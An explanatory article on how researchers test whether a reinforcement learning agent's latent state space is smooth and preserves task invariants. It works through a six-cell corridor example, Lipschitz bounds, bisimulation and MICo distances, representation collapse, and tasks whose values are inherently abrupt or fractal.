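# Testing whether a reinforcement learning agent's latent state space is smooth and preserves task invariants

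## What is a latent state space, and what would make it smooth or invariant?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. When the agent's input is a camera image, a neural network usually first turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its action. This list is the agent's latent state, and the space of all such lists is its latent state space.

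Training shapes this space, and the individual numbers seldom have an obvious meaning. Researchers who want to know how an agent represents its surroundings therefore look at the geometry, meaning which situations lie close together, far apart, or at the same point. Much of the testing concerns smoothness and invariance. In a smooth latent state space, nearby situations get nearby latent states, or nearby latent states get similar values and actions. An invariant space represents situations alike when they are equivalent for the task. Testing these properties requires choosing a distance for smoothness and deciding which differences don't matter for invariance, and both choices are easy to leave unstated.

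### The task, and a corridor to test it on

Researchers usually write a task down as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from time t as

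Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the return that the agent can expect from s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on.

A toy task shows most of what can go right or wrong. A robot moves through a U-shaped corridor of six cells. The upper row holds, from left to right, cells 3, 2 and 1, and the lower row holds cells 4, 5 and 6. A wall separates the rows except between cells 3 and 4, so the only route from cell 1 to cell 6 runs left along the top, down at the bend and right along the bottom. The robot can move left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0,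 and the discount factor is 0.9. The observations are images from an overhead camera. A lamp flickering in the corner of the image is a distractor, a part of the observation with no bearing on the task.

The best move from cell 5 earns the reward immediately, so the value there is 1. Each additional step away from the reward multiplies the value by 0.9.

An encoder φ is the part of a network that maps an observation o to a latent state z = φ(o). For the corridor, we will use a room encoder, which gives the robot's coordinates in the room, and a step encoder, which gives its step count along the corridor.

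| Cell | Room encoder | Step encoder | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.729 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | (2, 0) | 6 | episode over |

Both encoders ignore the lamp and distinguish all six cells, but they differ in which cells they place close together. Cells 2 and 5 are one unit apart in the room but three steps apart along the corridor, and cells 1 and 6 are also one unit apart in the room but five steps apart along the corridor.

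### Where the latent state sits in a real agent

Real agents do not come with a labelled latent state, so a tester has to decide which activations to read. The amount of input the encoder needs also varies. Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the encoder in its general form as a function of several past observations, because one image often does not determine the state. One image is enough in the corridor, but a single frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is moving. Agents for Atari video games therefore often take a stack of recent frames.

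The deep Q-network (DQN) is a value-based agent, which means it learns action values and uses them to choose what to do. Its network takes recent frames of a game and outputs an estimate of Q(s, a) for each action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploratory moves. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Testers usually read the latent state from the last hidden layer. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) examined networks in which this layer held 512 numbers for each game state.

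Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns a policy directly. After each batch of experience, it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a learned value function had predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. To prevent harmfully large policy changes, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clip the ratio between an action's new and old probability, for instance to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to push the ratio further. The policy and value function can share a network or use separate ones. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for simulated robots, but *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that sharing is the common practice in image-based tasks.

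When an agent has separate policy and value networks, each observation has two latent states, which can be quite different. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents of this kind on Atari games and simulated robots, and took the latent state from the layer before the output, as is usual. They counted how many directions in latent space account for 99 per cent of the variance, a measure they call feature rank. In the game Phoenix, the policy network's feature rank collapsed while the value network's was still high, so a tester who measured only the value network would have missed the collapse.

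A world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, ẑ′ = f(z, a), where the prime marks the next time step and the hat marks a prediction. Generative world models also produce images, and an encoder that supports reconstructing those images must keep whatever appears in them, such as the lamp in the corridor. Botteghi and colleagues consider this the major flaw of reconstruction, because background textures matter for the image but are often irrelevant to the task.

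Joint-embedding world models learn by comparing predicted latent states with encoded ones. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) describes this as the standard way to learn a world model without reconstructing images. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an encoder with about 5 million parameters maps each frame to a latent state, and a predictor with about 10 million parameters estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action. Training minimises the squared distance ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² between this estimate and the encoding of the frame that actually followed, plus one further penalty. The training data contains no rewards. To act, the system encodes an image of the goal, tries many action sequences in the model, and keeps those whose final predicted latent state is closest to the goal's latent state. This agent chooses its actions using distances in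 latent space, so the meaning of those distances matters in practice, unlike in DQN. A world model also has two kinds of latent state to test, encoded and predicted, and the predicted states drift as prediction errors accumulate.

### The definitions

The six terms below recur throughout the literature. In the formulas, d and D are distances, f is any function under test, g is a change to the situation, a is an action and r is the reward that follows it.

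| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′), with K modest | A small change in the chosen distance d produces only a small change in f. |
| Lipschitz constant | K = sup D(f(x), f(x′)) / d(x, x′) | K is the largest ratio of output change to input change that f ever shows. |
| Invariance | φ(g·o) = φ(o) | The encoder gives the same latent state before and after the change g. |
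| Equivariance | φ(g·o) = T(φ(o)) | The latent state changes in a fixed way T, which depends on g and not on the observation. |
| Sufficiency | P(r, z′ given z, a) = P(r, z′ given o, a) | The latent state keeps everything needed to predict the reward and the next latent state. |
| Collapse | φ(o₁) ≈ φ(o₂) for different situations | The encoder maps situations that matter differently to the same or nearly the same latent state. |

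The function f in the first two rows can be almost any function. Researchers who call a latent space smooth do not always mean the same f, so an agent can pass one smoothness test and fail another. Botteghi and colleagues take f to be the encoder, so similar observations should get similar latent states. Echchahed and Castro apply the requirement to the map from latent states to values, so nearby latent states should have similar values even when their observations look nothing alike. *DeepMDP* (2019) applies the same constant to the transition function of a latent model as well as to its values.

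Let f be the value, compared across the five cells in which the robot can still act. Under the room encoder, the largest ratio comes from cells 2 and 5, which lie one unit apart and differ in value by 0.271, so the Lipschitz constant is 0.271. Under the step encoder, the largest ratio comes from cells 4 and 5, and the constant is 0.1. The task and the values are the same under both encoders, so the difference comes only from where the cells are placed. Every function on a finite set of distinct latent states has a finite Lipschitz constant, so a test is informative only if it reports how large the constant is.

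Invariance and equivariance both describe how an encoder responds to a task invariance, which is a change that leaves rewards and the effects of actions the same, possibly after renaming the actions. Switching the lamp on or off is a simple example, and both corridor encoders are invariant to it. Mirroring the corridor, including the goal, also leaves the task the same once "left" and "right" are swapped. The step encoder is invariant to mirroring because it still numbers the cells 1 to 6 from start to goal. The room encoder is equivariant because mirroring changes its first coordinate from x to 2 − x in every cell and leaves the second unchanged. Convolutional layers, the standard building block for image encoders, are equivariant to shifts by construction, because shifting the image and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output. An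 MDP homomorphism is a mapping that merges states and actions that are equivalent after a relabelling like the left-right swap.

Invariance alone does not make a latent space useful. An encoder that outputs zero for every picture is invariant to the lamp, the mirroring and everything else. It is also perfectly smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 0 from observation to latent state. Any test that rewards only invariance or smoothness will give this encoder a perfect score.

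Sufficiency rules this out. In the corridor, moving right earns a reward only in cell 5, so a sufficient encoder must separate cell 5 from the other cells. Cell 4 is the only cell from which moving right leads to cell 5, so it also needs its own latent state. Repeating the argument back along the corridor shows that the single reward is enough to make all five cells distinct. A bisimulation metric applies the same reasoning to measure how different two states are, using a distance that grows with the difference in their rewards and in where their actions lead. Both corridor encoders are sufficient in the original corridor, so sufficiency gives no basis for choosing between them.

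That argument depended on the reward. Without r in the definition, a constant encoder satisfies it, since a latent state that never changes is trivial to predict. Joint-embedding world models trained without rewards face this problem, and Maes and colleagues note that their prediction loss alone has this solution. They add a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. To compute it, they project the latent states onto 1,024 random lines and test whether the values on each line are normally distributed, which they are not if every state is the same point. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) instead trains the encoder so that the action can be recovered from two successive latent states. Rewards help only if they are frequent enough to affect training. *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous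 Action Spaces* (Botteghi, Alaa and colleagues, 2021) warns that encoders trained on prediction without reconstruction may collapse, especially when rewards are sparse. A robot that moves through the corridor at random seldom reaches cell 6, so a model that always predicts a reward of zero is seldom wrong.

Collapse also happens in agents that train on reward. Feature rank declined in five of the six Atari games that Moalla and colleagues studied. When collapse was complete, the units in the policy's last hidden layer were dead, so the policy's output depended only on constant bias terms, and the agent drew its actions from the same near-uniform distribution in every state.

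Complete collapse is easy to detect, but partial collapse is harder because the latent states can still vary a great deal. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that the usual safeguards can miss the selective loss of information about cause and effect because they control overall statistics such as variance, rank and covariance. In the corridor example, a third encoder might record the robot's column and the state of the lamp. Its output would vary from frame to frame, but it would merge cell 2 with cell 5, where the same move to the right has opposite consequences. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* similarly reports that three methods that avoid collapse, including LeWorldModel, still mixed tipped cups with upright ones in latent space.

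### Where the idea came from

Robotics supplied much of the early thinking. Jonschkowski and Brock (2014), in *State Representation Learning in Robotics*, argued that physics restricts how the world can change and how a robot can change it, and that a robot could use this knowledge to learn what its state is. They proposed five "robotic priors" and tested them on simulated slot-car racing and on navigation among moving distractors, where the learned representations greatly improved generalisation. One prior, simplicity, favours few dimensions. *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors* (2017) states the other four as training losses:

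- temporal coherence: states close in time lie close in latent space;
- proportionality: the same action changes the latent state by the same amount;
- repeatability: in similar states, the same action also changes it in the same direction;
- causality: two states lie apart if the same action earns different rewards in them.

The slow-change idea is older than these priors. It usually means minimising the average of ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖². Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) point out in *State Representation Learning for Control* that this loss alone leads to constant values, and they describe adding a second loss that drives different states apart to prevent this.

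The corridor shows why any one of these priors is a weak basis for choosing an encoder. Temporal coherence rates the room encoder and the step encoder equally, because every successful move shifts the latent state by exactly one unit under both. Causality favours the step encoder, which places cells 2 and 5 three units apart, while the room encoder places them one unit apart. Repeatability penalises the step encoder at the bend, where moving right lowers the count from cell 3 but raises it from cell 4, while the two moves are identical in room coordinates.

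The other early approach was to plot a trained DQN's activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies such plots as latent space visualisation. Zahavy and colleagues mapped 120,000 game states this way, coloured the points by hand-crafted features such as the player's position or number of lives, and followed the agent's path from cluster to cluster. They concluded that DQN had grouped the game's states into a hierarchy, although it had not been explicitly trained to do so.

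They also gave a reason not to expect smoothness everywhere. In the submarine game Seaquest, surfacing with a rescued diver on board refills the air supply, but surfacing without one costs a life. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, so two almost identical images can call for opposite actions. An encoder that placed those images close together would make the right policy harder to learn.

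## Why is smoothness taken as a sign of good structure, and smooth by which distance?

Many researchers treat a smooth latent space as well organised, although the Seaquest example counts against expecting smoothness everywhere. Some of their reasons are theorems that bound the error in an agent's values or plans when certain functions have small Lipschitz constants. Other reasons concern how physical systems move and what a person can discern in a latent space. All of these reasons depend on a choice of distance, and situations that are close under one distance can be far apart under another.

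### What a small Lipschitz constant guarantees

In a value network, the layers after the encoder, often called the head, turn the latent state into a value. If the head is a simple function, the encoder must have done most of the work. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, express this with a standard inequality:

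complexity(V ∘ φ) ≤ L · complexity(φ)

V ∘ φ is the whole function from observation to value, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the head. Complexity means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. When L is small, the agent should learn the head quickly, which helps if it keeps its encoder and moves to a new task. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the argument to rewards. Lowering the Lipschitz constant of the reward, as a function of the state representation, also lowers the upper bound on the value function's Lipschitz constant.

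However, a small L can have causes other than good structure. If we multiply every latent state by ten, L falls tenfold, complexity(φ) rises tenfold, and the bound doesn't change. So the size of L is meaningless until the tester fixes a scale for the latent space. The encoder could also output the value itself as its only number, so that the head only has to copy its input. If the goal were in the middle of a straight corridor, this encoder would merge cells to the left of the goal with cells to the right, even though the robot has to move in opposite directions from them. Wang, Miahi and colleagues expect representations that specialise in one value function to do badly when the agent has to learn another.

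*DeepMDP* puts smoothness to a different use, which is to show that a world model can stand in for the real task. Suppose the model predicts rewards as well as latent states. Let ε_R be its largest error on a reward and ε_P its largest error on the next latent state, taken over all states and actions. Then, for any policy whose values in the model have Lipschitz constant K_V,

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (ε_R + γ K_V ε_P) / (1 − γ)

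where Q is the true action value and Q̄ is the action value inside the model. A wrong prediction puts the model at most ε_P away from the right latent state, and smoothness limits the resulting error in value to K_V ε_P. The same error can occur again at every later step, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the discounted total.

A companion theorem concerns the latent states themselves:

|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K_V · d(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)) + 2 (ε_R + γ K_V ε_P) / (1 − γ)

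If the model makes no errors, the last term vanishes and two situations with different action values cannot share a latent state, which rules out the kind of collapse that would ruin value prediction. The guarantee needs small errors everywhere, which nobody can check in a large task. *DeepMDP* therefore proves a second version for errors averaged over the states that the policy visits, but its error term grows as the policy visits either of the two compared states less often, in inverse proportion to the visit frequency.

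Both results need a finite K_V. If the model's rewards have Lipschitz constant K_R and its transitions have constant K_P, the optimal policy's values have constant at most

K_V = K_R / (1 − γ K_P), provided that K_P < 1/γ

The condition keeps neighbouring trajectories from separating faster than discounting shrinks their importance. With γ = 0.9, K_P has to stay below 1.11, and the bound loosens quickly as K_P approaches that value. With K_R = 1 and errors of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, a K_P of 1 gives a K_V of 10, and the model's values can be off by at most 1. Raising K_P to 1.1 increases K_V to 100 and the bound to 9.1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so a bound of 9.1 guarantees almost nothing. *DeepMDP* acknowledges that the condition is relatively strong, but notes that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

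Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study agents that update their policy only on trajectories generated by a world model. They ask how far the policy's return in the model, Ĵ, can differ from its return J in the real task. In the notation above, with K_π for the Lipschitz constant of the policy, their answer is

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + ε_P · γ K_R (1 + K_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ K_P (1 + K_π))]

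provided that γ K_P (1 + K_π) < 1. Lowering any of the three Lipschitz constants tightens this bound or leaves it unchanged, so the paper recommends representations that lower them. It also derives a link between smoothness and straight latent trajectories.

The recommendation holds only "at fixed" errors, but a new encoder changes the errors along with the constants. Timor and colleagues warn that a smoother representation might make the dynamics harder to predict, and that the added error could outweigh the benefit of smoothness. The theorem's condition also excludes some well-behaved systems. Suppose the next state is s + a and the policy is a = −0.5s, which steers back towards 0. Each step halves the distance between any two trajectories, so they converge. But K_P is 1 and K_π is 0.5, so with γ = 0.9 the product is 1.35 and the theorem does not apply.

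Timor and colleagues checked the inequality on 525 small problems for which they knew the constants. It held every time, and in a few cases the real gap almost reached the bound. In the median case, though, the bound was about 65 times too large. A tester can't use a bound this loose to decide which of two reasonable encoders is better.

The corridor also shows that an encoder can violate these conditions and still give smooth values. Moving down takes the robot from cell 3 to cell 4, but in cell 2 a wall keeps it in place. Under the room encoder, this move increases the distance between the two latent states from 1 to 1.41, more than the 1.11 that *DeepMDP* allows. The step encoder exceeds the limit by more, because moving right from cells 3 and 4 increases the distance from 1 to 3. Yet the values are smooth under both encoders, with constants of 0.271 and 0.1. The theorems give sufficient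 conditions for trusting a model, not necessary ones, so an encoder that violates them may still be good.

The remaining arguments are less formal. An image of a pendulum contains thousands of pixels, but the pendulum's angle and angular velocity determine what it does next, and both change gradually. Botteghi and colleagues point out that many dynamical systems can likewise be described with a few variables, and they hope that finding those variables will give some insight into black-box agents. If the latent state tracks such variables, it should change gradually too.

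A latent space is also easier for people to interpret when nearby points represent similar situations, because they can look at a few examples from one region and guess what the rest of it contains. Zahavy and colleagues relied on this when they coloured their maps of DQN's activations and named the clusters.

### Distances that come from the task

We still need to define "near". *DeepMDP* measures distance between latent states, but training has arranged those states, so judging the arrangement requires a separate distance between the situations they represent. Pixel distance is a poor candidate because, in the corridor images, the flickering lamp may change more pixels than a move from one cell to the next.

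Bisimulation gives a distance between states that depends only on their rewards and on where actions lead. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. *DeepMDP* gives an example from the Atari game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colours vary at random without affecting play. Two screens that differ only in these colours are bisimilar, no matter how much their pixels differ.

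This relation is all or nothing. Two states whose rewards differ by a hair count as no more alike than two states with nothing in common, and, as Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, remarks, probabilities estimated from data will almost never match exactly. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup therefore turned the relation into a distance in 2004. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) traces the idea to earlier work on labelled Markov processes. The bisimulation metric is the solution of

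d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

where R(s, a) is the reward and P(s, a) the distribution over next states. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance. It is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other when moving probability from one state to another costs d. The formula contains d on both sides, so one starts with d = 0 for every pair and applies it over and over until the numbers settle. The difference between the optimal values of two states never exceeds their distance, |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t), where the star marks the best possible policy.

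Castro calls the metric pessimistic because it takes the maximum over actions, so a single bad action that no sensible agent would take can push two states apart. In Castro's example, two states have the same optimal value, 10K for any reward K, but are 10K apart. The best action is called a in one state and b in the other, but the metric compares a with a and b with b.

Castro's remedy is to compare only what a given policy π does. For a deterministic task and policy, the on-policy bisimulation metric solves

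d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ d(s′, t′)

where r(s) is the reward that π earns in s, and s′ is the state it reaches next. This distance bounds the difference between the policy's own values, |Vπ(s) − Vπ(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

We can now ask which cell of the corridor is more like cell 5, cell 2 or cell 4. Let the policy always move forward, and let cell 6 keep the robot and pay nothing more. Then r(5) = 1 and the other rewards are 0. Working back from the end,

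- d(5, 6) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- d(4, 5) = 1 + 0.9 × d(5, 6) = 1.9
- d(4, 6) = 0 + 0.9 × d(5, 6) = 0.9
- d(3, 6) = 0 + 0.9 × d(4, 6) = 0.81
- d(2, 5) = 1 + 0.9 × d(3, 6) = 1.729

| Measured from cell 5 | Cell 2 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Room distance | 1 | 1 |
| Step distance | 3 | 1 |
| On-policy bisimulation distance | 1.729 | 1.9 |
| Difference in value | 0.271 | 0.1 |

Cells 2 and 4 are equally far from cell 5 by room distance, and cell 4 is nearer by step distance. By bisimulation distance, cell 2 is nearer, at 1.729 compared with 1.9 for cell 4, although cell 4 has almost the same value as cell 5. Cell 1, at the far end of the corridor, is nearer still, at 1.656. Castro's bound holds throughout, since the values of cells 2 and 4 differ from cell 5's by only 0.271 and 0.1, less than their bisimulation distances. But the bound doesn't require the distances to follow the same order as the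 differences in value.

The order reverses because the on-policy distance uses absolute differences in reward. In a deterministic task, it adds up |r(sₖ) − r(tₖ)| over all future steps k, each discounted by γᵏ. The robot earns its reward immediately from cell 5 and one step later from cell 4, so the distance between them is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. In the difference between the two cells' values, the same two numbers have opposite signs and mostly cancel. From cell 2 the reward comes later, so its mismatch adds only 0.729. The original metric, which takes the maximum over all four moves, still reverses the order, with cell 2 at 1.590 and cell 4 at 1.9.

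Each of these distances can be appropriate, depending on what matters in the task. Being one step from a reward differs from being about to collect it if the timing of rewards matters, but the two are nearly the same if only the total matters. An encoder whose latent distances match step distance perfectly would still score badly in a test against bisimulation distance, and we would learn nothing from that score about how well the agent handles the corridor.

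### A version that agents can learn from samples

Bisimulation metrics also have three practical drawbacks, according to *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021). The computation required grows with the fifth power of the number of states, estimates from sampled transitions are generally biased, and the original metric does not bound the values of policies other than the optimal one.

Their alternative, MICo, stands for "matching under independent couplings". It follows a policy π and replaces the Wasserstein distance with a plain average:

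U(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ E[U(x′, y′)]

where x′ and y′ are next states drawn independently under π. An agent can therefore learn U from pairs of remembered transitions, in much the same way as it learns a value. If rewards depend only on the state, and the agent keeps updating every pair with suitably shrinking steps, its estimates converge to the true U. The bound |Vπ(x) − Vπ(y)| ≤ U(x, y) holds too. In the corridor, where nothing is random, MICo gives exactly the on-policy bisimulation distances above.

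Two next states sampled independently from the same state x usually differ, so the distance U(x, x) from x to itself can be positive. In ordinary geometry, a latent vector's distance from itself is always zero. Castro and colleagues therefore use the lengths of the latent vectors to represent the self-distances, and the angle between two vectors to represent the reduced distance U(x, y) − ½U(x, x) − ½U(y, y).

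The bound on values does not always hold after this last step. In their two-state counterexample, one state has a value of about 1.8 and the other a value of 0. The MICo distance between them is 1.82, which satisfies the bound, but the reduced distance is only 1.29. On randomly generated tasks, the reduced distance still exceeded the difference in values on average, and was closer to it than the MICo distance was. So the bound is guaranteed for the MICo distance between situations, but the angles a tester would measure in latent space only tend to satisfy it.

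### Which distances suit values?

*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) sorts the available distances by the functions that are smooth under them. At one extreme, the identity metric puts every pair of different states at distance 1. Every bounded function is then smooth, but no state has neighbours from which an agent could generalise. At the other extreme, the trivial metric puts all states at distance 0, so only constant functions are smooth. A useful metric has to be coarse enough to give states neighbours and fine enough that those neighbours have similar values.

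| Metric | Two states are close when | What is guaranteed to be smooth | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate abstraction | a chosen function differs by at most a set tolerance | nothing | merges states that differ in the chosen function |
| Bisimulation relation, as a 0-or-1 distance | rewards and transitions match exactly | optimal action values | isolates most states |
| Bisimulation metric | rewards and transitions are similar for every action | optimal action values | tends to keep states apart |
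| Lax bisimulation metric | they are similar once actions are matched up | optimal state values | loses the optimal action values |
| On-policy bisimulation metric | one policy has similar consequences | that policy's values | depends on the policy |
| Optimal-value metric | optimal action values are similar | optimal action values | requires those values |
| All-policy value metric | action values are similar under every policy | action values of every policy | very costly to compute exactly |

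Le Lan and colleagues concluded that most of the commonly discussed metrics are poorly suited to algorithms that turn representations into values. Approximate abstractions are too coarse because they put states at distance 0 even when the function of interest differs slightly between them, and no Lipschitz constant can bound a change in output over zero distance. The 0-or-1 distances are too fine because they leave almost every state in a group of its own. The original bisimulation metric guarantees smooth values, but it separates two states whenever some sequence of actions could tell them apart, even if that sequence makes no difference to how well the agent can do. Le Lan and colleagues introduced the two value metrics at the bottom of the table to avoid these problems.

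To measure how much this matters, they generated 100 random tasks with 200 states and 5 actions each, revealed the optimal values of some states, and guessed every other state's value from its nearest revealed neighbour. The lax bisimulation metric, which allows a relabelling of actions as MDP homomorphisms do, gave the best guesses for state values. It failed for action values, because two states can be close under it even if "left" in one corresponds to "right" in the other. The optimal-value metric did best for action values, and a version of the all-policy metric based on 50 sampled policies also beat the bisimulation metric.

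The optimal-value metric's success is not very surprising, since the metric is built from the same numbers used in the test. The lax metric is more instructive because, on the same tasks, it was the best choice for one quantity and useless for another.

### When the task itself is abrupt

Some roughness comes from the world, though the arguments so far have treated it as a fault of the representation. When a foot hits the ground or a box resting on a slope starts to slide, velocities change almost instantly. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, blame unrealistic predictions of such events on the common assumption that motion is continuous. Hochlehnert and Sæmundsson (2021), in *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks*, add that generic networks can approximate contact dynamics but usually need large amounts of data and often perform badly over longer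 forecasts. This limits the argument from physics, because a latent state that accurately tracks a bouncing ball's velocity has to change abruptly at each bounce.

Values can also jump. *DeepMDP* discusses two nearly identical frames of Pong in which only the player's paddle has moved. Just before the ball arrives, a small shift of the paddle determines whether the player can still reach it. If the game were deterministic, the optimal value would be a step function of the paddle's position, so it would have no finite Lipschitz constant. Random disturbances in the game turn the step into a steep slope.

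Walls have the same effect on room distance. If cells 2 and 5 lay a tenth of a unit apart on either side of a thin wall, their values would still differ by 0.271, and the Lipschitz constant under the room encoder would be at least 2.71. An abrupt, sparse reward loosens the theoretical bounds without necessarily making the values rough. Suppose we cut the corridor into cells a tenth as long and adjust the discount so that values shrink by the same factor per unit of travel as before. The reward still jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cells, so the reward's Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 10. But the values along the corridor still change by only about 0.1 per unit, because a robot close to the goal will reach it soon.

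Values can be rough even when rewards and dynamics are both smooth. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, consider how fast nearby trajectories separate under a deterministic policy. If the gap grows like e^(λt), the number λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of chaos. The values are Lipschitz when λ < −log γ. Above that threshold, the authors can guarantee only the weaker property

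|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ C · |s − t|^α, with α = −log γ / λ

called Hölder continuity. Since α is then below 1, the function can be infinitely steep at a point, and its graph can be a fractal. The threshold amounts to e^λ < 1/γ, which is *DeepMDP*'s condition with the long-run rate of separation in place of the worst single step.

In their example, a point moves between −1 and 1, the policy doubles its position at every step until it reaches an edge, and the cost at each step is the distance from 0. A point that starts at exactly 0 stays there and has a total cost of 0. With γ = 0.9, a point that starts at 0.001 reaches the edge after ten steps and has a total cost of about 3.9, out of a possible 10. The average slope between the two starts is about 3,900, and it grows without limit as the second start approaches 0.

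No encoder can remove such a slope. The Lipschitz constant of V ∘ φ is at most the encoder's constant times the head's, so in this example the two constants must multiply to at least 3,900. An encoder can make the head less steep only by spreading out the situations near 0, which makes the encoder itself steep. One smoothness test requires similar states to get similar latent states, and another requires similar latent states to have similar values. On a task like this, a good agent must fail one of the two, because passing the first requires a steep head and passing the second requires a steep encoder.

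Such tasks also occur outside textbook examples. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) shows fractal landscapes in several MuJoCo environments, the simulated robots on which researchers commonly test control. In these landscapes, a small change to the policy's parameters changes the return sharply. This roughness is in the space of policies, but in the theory of Wang, Herbert and Gao, the same divergence of trajectories produces both kinds of roughness.

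*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes a task whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. Each of the two actions doubles the number and keeps only the fractional part, and one also adds a tiny shift. The reward is roughly 1 whenever the number is at least a half. The optimal value function is a fractal with no derivative anywhere, and for γ = 0.9 the optimal policy switches between the actions across 2,048 separate intervals. A variant with Lipschitz dynamics behaves the same way. Dong and colleagues also found complicated action-value functions in many randomly generated one-dimensional tasks.

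*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared how well neural networks could approximate the transitions, the rewards and the optimal action values. In every environment tried, the errors were much larger for the action values. The action values used as targets were themselves estimates from a trained agent, but the result agrees with the theory that an easily predictable environment can have action values that are hard to represent.

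Le Lan and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy with a finite set of actions can be continuous on a connected state space only if it always picks the same action. If the agent moves left in one region and right in another, its action must change abruptly somewhere between them. A test that requires nearby latent states to produce the same action will therefore find violations in any agent that takes more than one action, unless its latent states form disconnected regions.

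### What can still be smooth

One reply is to use a distance defined by the task, such as the bisimulation metric. Under this metric, optimal action values have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every task, however many walls and collisions it contains, because the metric puts states with different values far apart. This property comes from the metric and holds whatever the agent has learned, so evidence about the agent has to come from comparing its latent distances with bisimulation distances.

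*DeepMDP* provides half of that comparison. For a smooth latent model with small errors, the bisimulation distance between two states is at most a constant times their latent distance, plus an error term. States that differ for the task therefore can't be close together in latent space. The inequality still allows equivalent states to be far apart, so a model that satisfies it could still represent the lamp in the corridor. Researchers therefore test separately for irrelevant information, and some train encoders directly on bisimulation distances.

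Another reply is to keep physical distance but ask for smoothness only between contacts, as in the design of ContactNets. The network learns the distances between bodies and the geometry of their contacts, which vary smoothly, and the rules of contact produce the jump when a distance reaches zero. After training on 60 seconds of real data, it predicted realistic impacts and sticking, without bodies passing through each other. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (2021) studies why learning smooth functions that define a jump implicitly can work better than learning the jump itself. Hochlehnert and Sæmundsson succeeded with networks that build in the structure of contact, and found that an idealised sense of touch was a key part of making the problem tractable.

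Under this reply, a tester would measure Lipschitz constants separately within each contact regime, for example while a foot is in the air and while it is on the ground. This seems reasonable as long as someone sets the boundaries beforehand, using the physics of the task. If the tester can draw a boundary wherever the latent states jump, every encoder will pass the test.

*DeepMDP* also considers another measure of smoothness, the total amount of change across the space. This can help with a value function like the one in Pong, which is flat except for one steep stretch. Its Lipschitz constant is large because that depends only on the steepest point, but its total change is modest. The bound on the model's value errors has a counterpart for this measure, but the theorem that situations with different values stay apart in latent space does not.

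The argument from readability has a further weakness, which none of these replies removes. A smooth space can be unreadable, at least number by number. For example, the room encoder outputs two numbers, the robot's column and row. Rotating that output by 30 degrees preserves every distance and Lipschitz constant, but makes each number a mixture of column and row that a person would struggle to name. With 512 numbers per latent state, there are vastly more ways to mix them, and no test based on distances can detect the mixing.

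A rough space can also be easy to read. Suppose an encoder has one output for each cell of the corridor and switches on only the one for the robot's cell. All cells are then equally far apart in the latent space, as under the identity metric, so the latent distances don't reflect the corridor's layout. But anyone who knows which output matches which cell can easily tell where the robot is.

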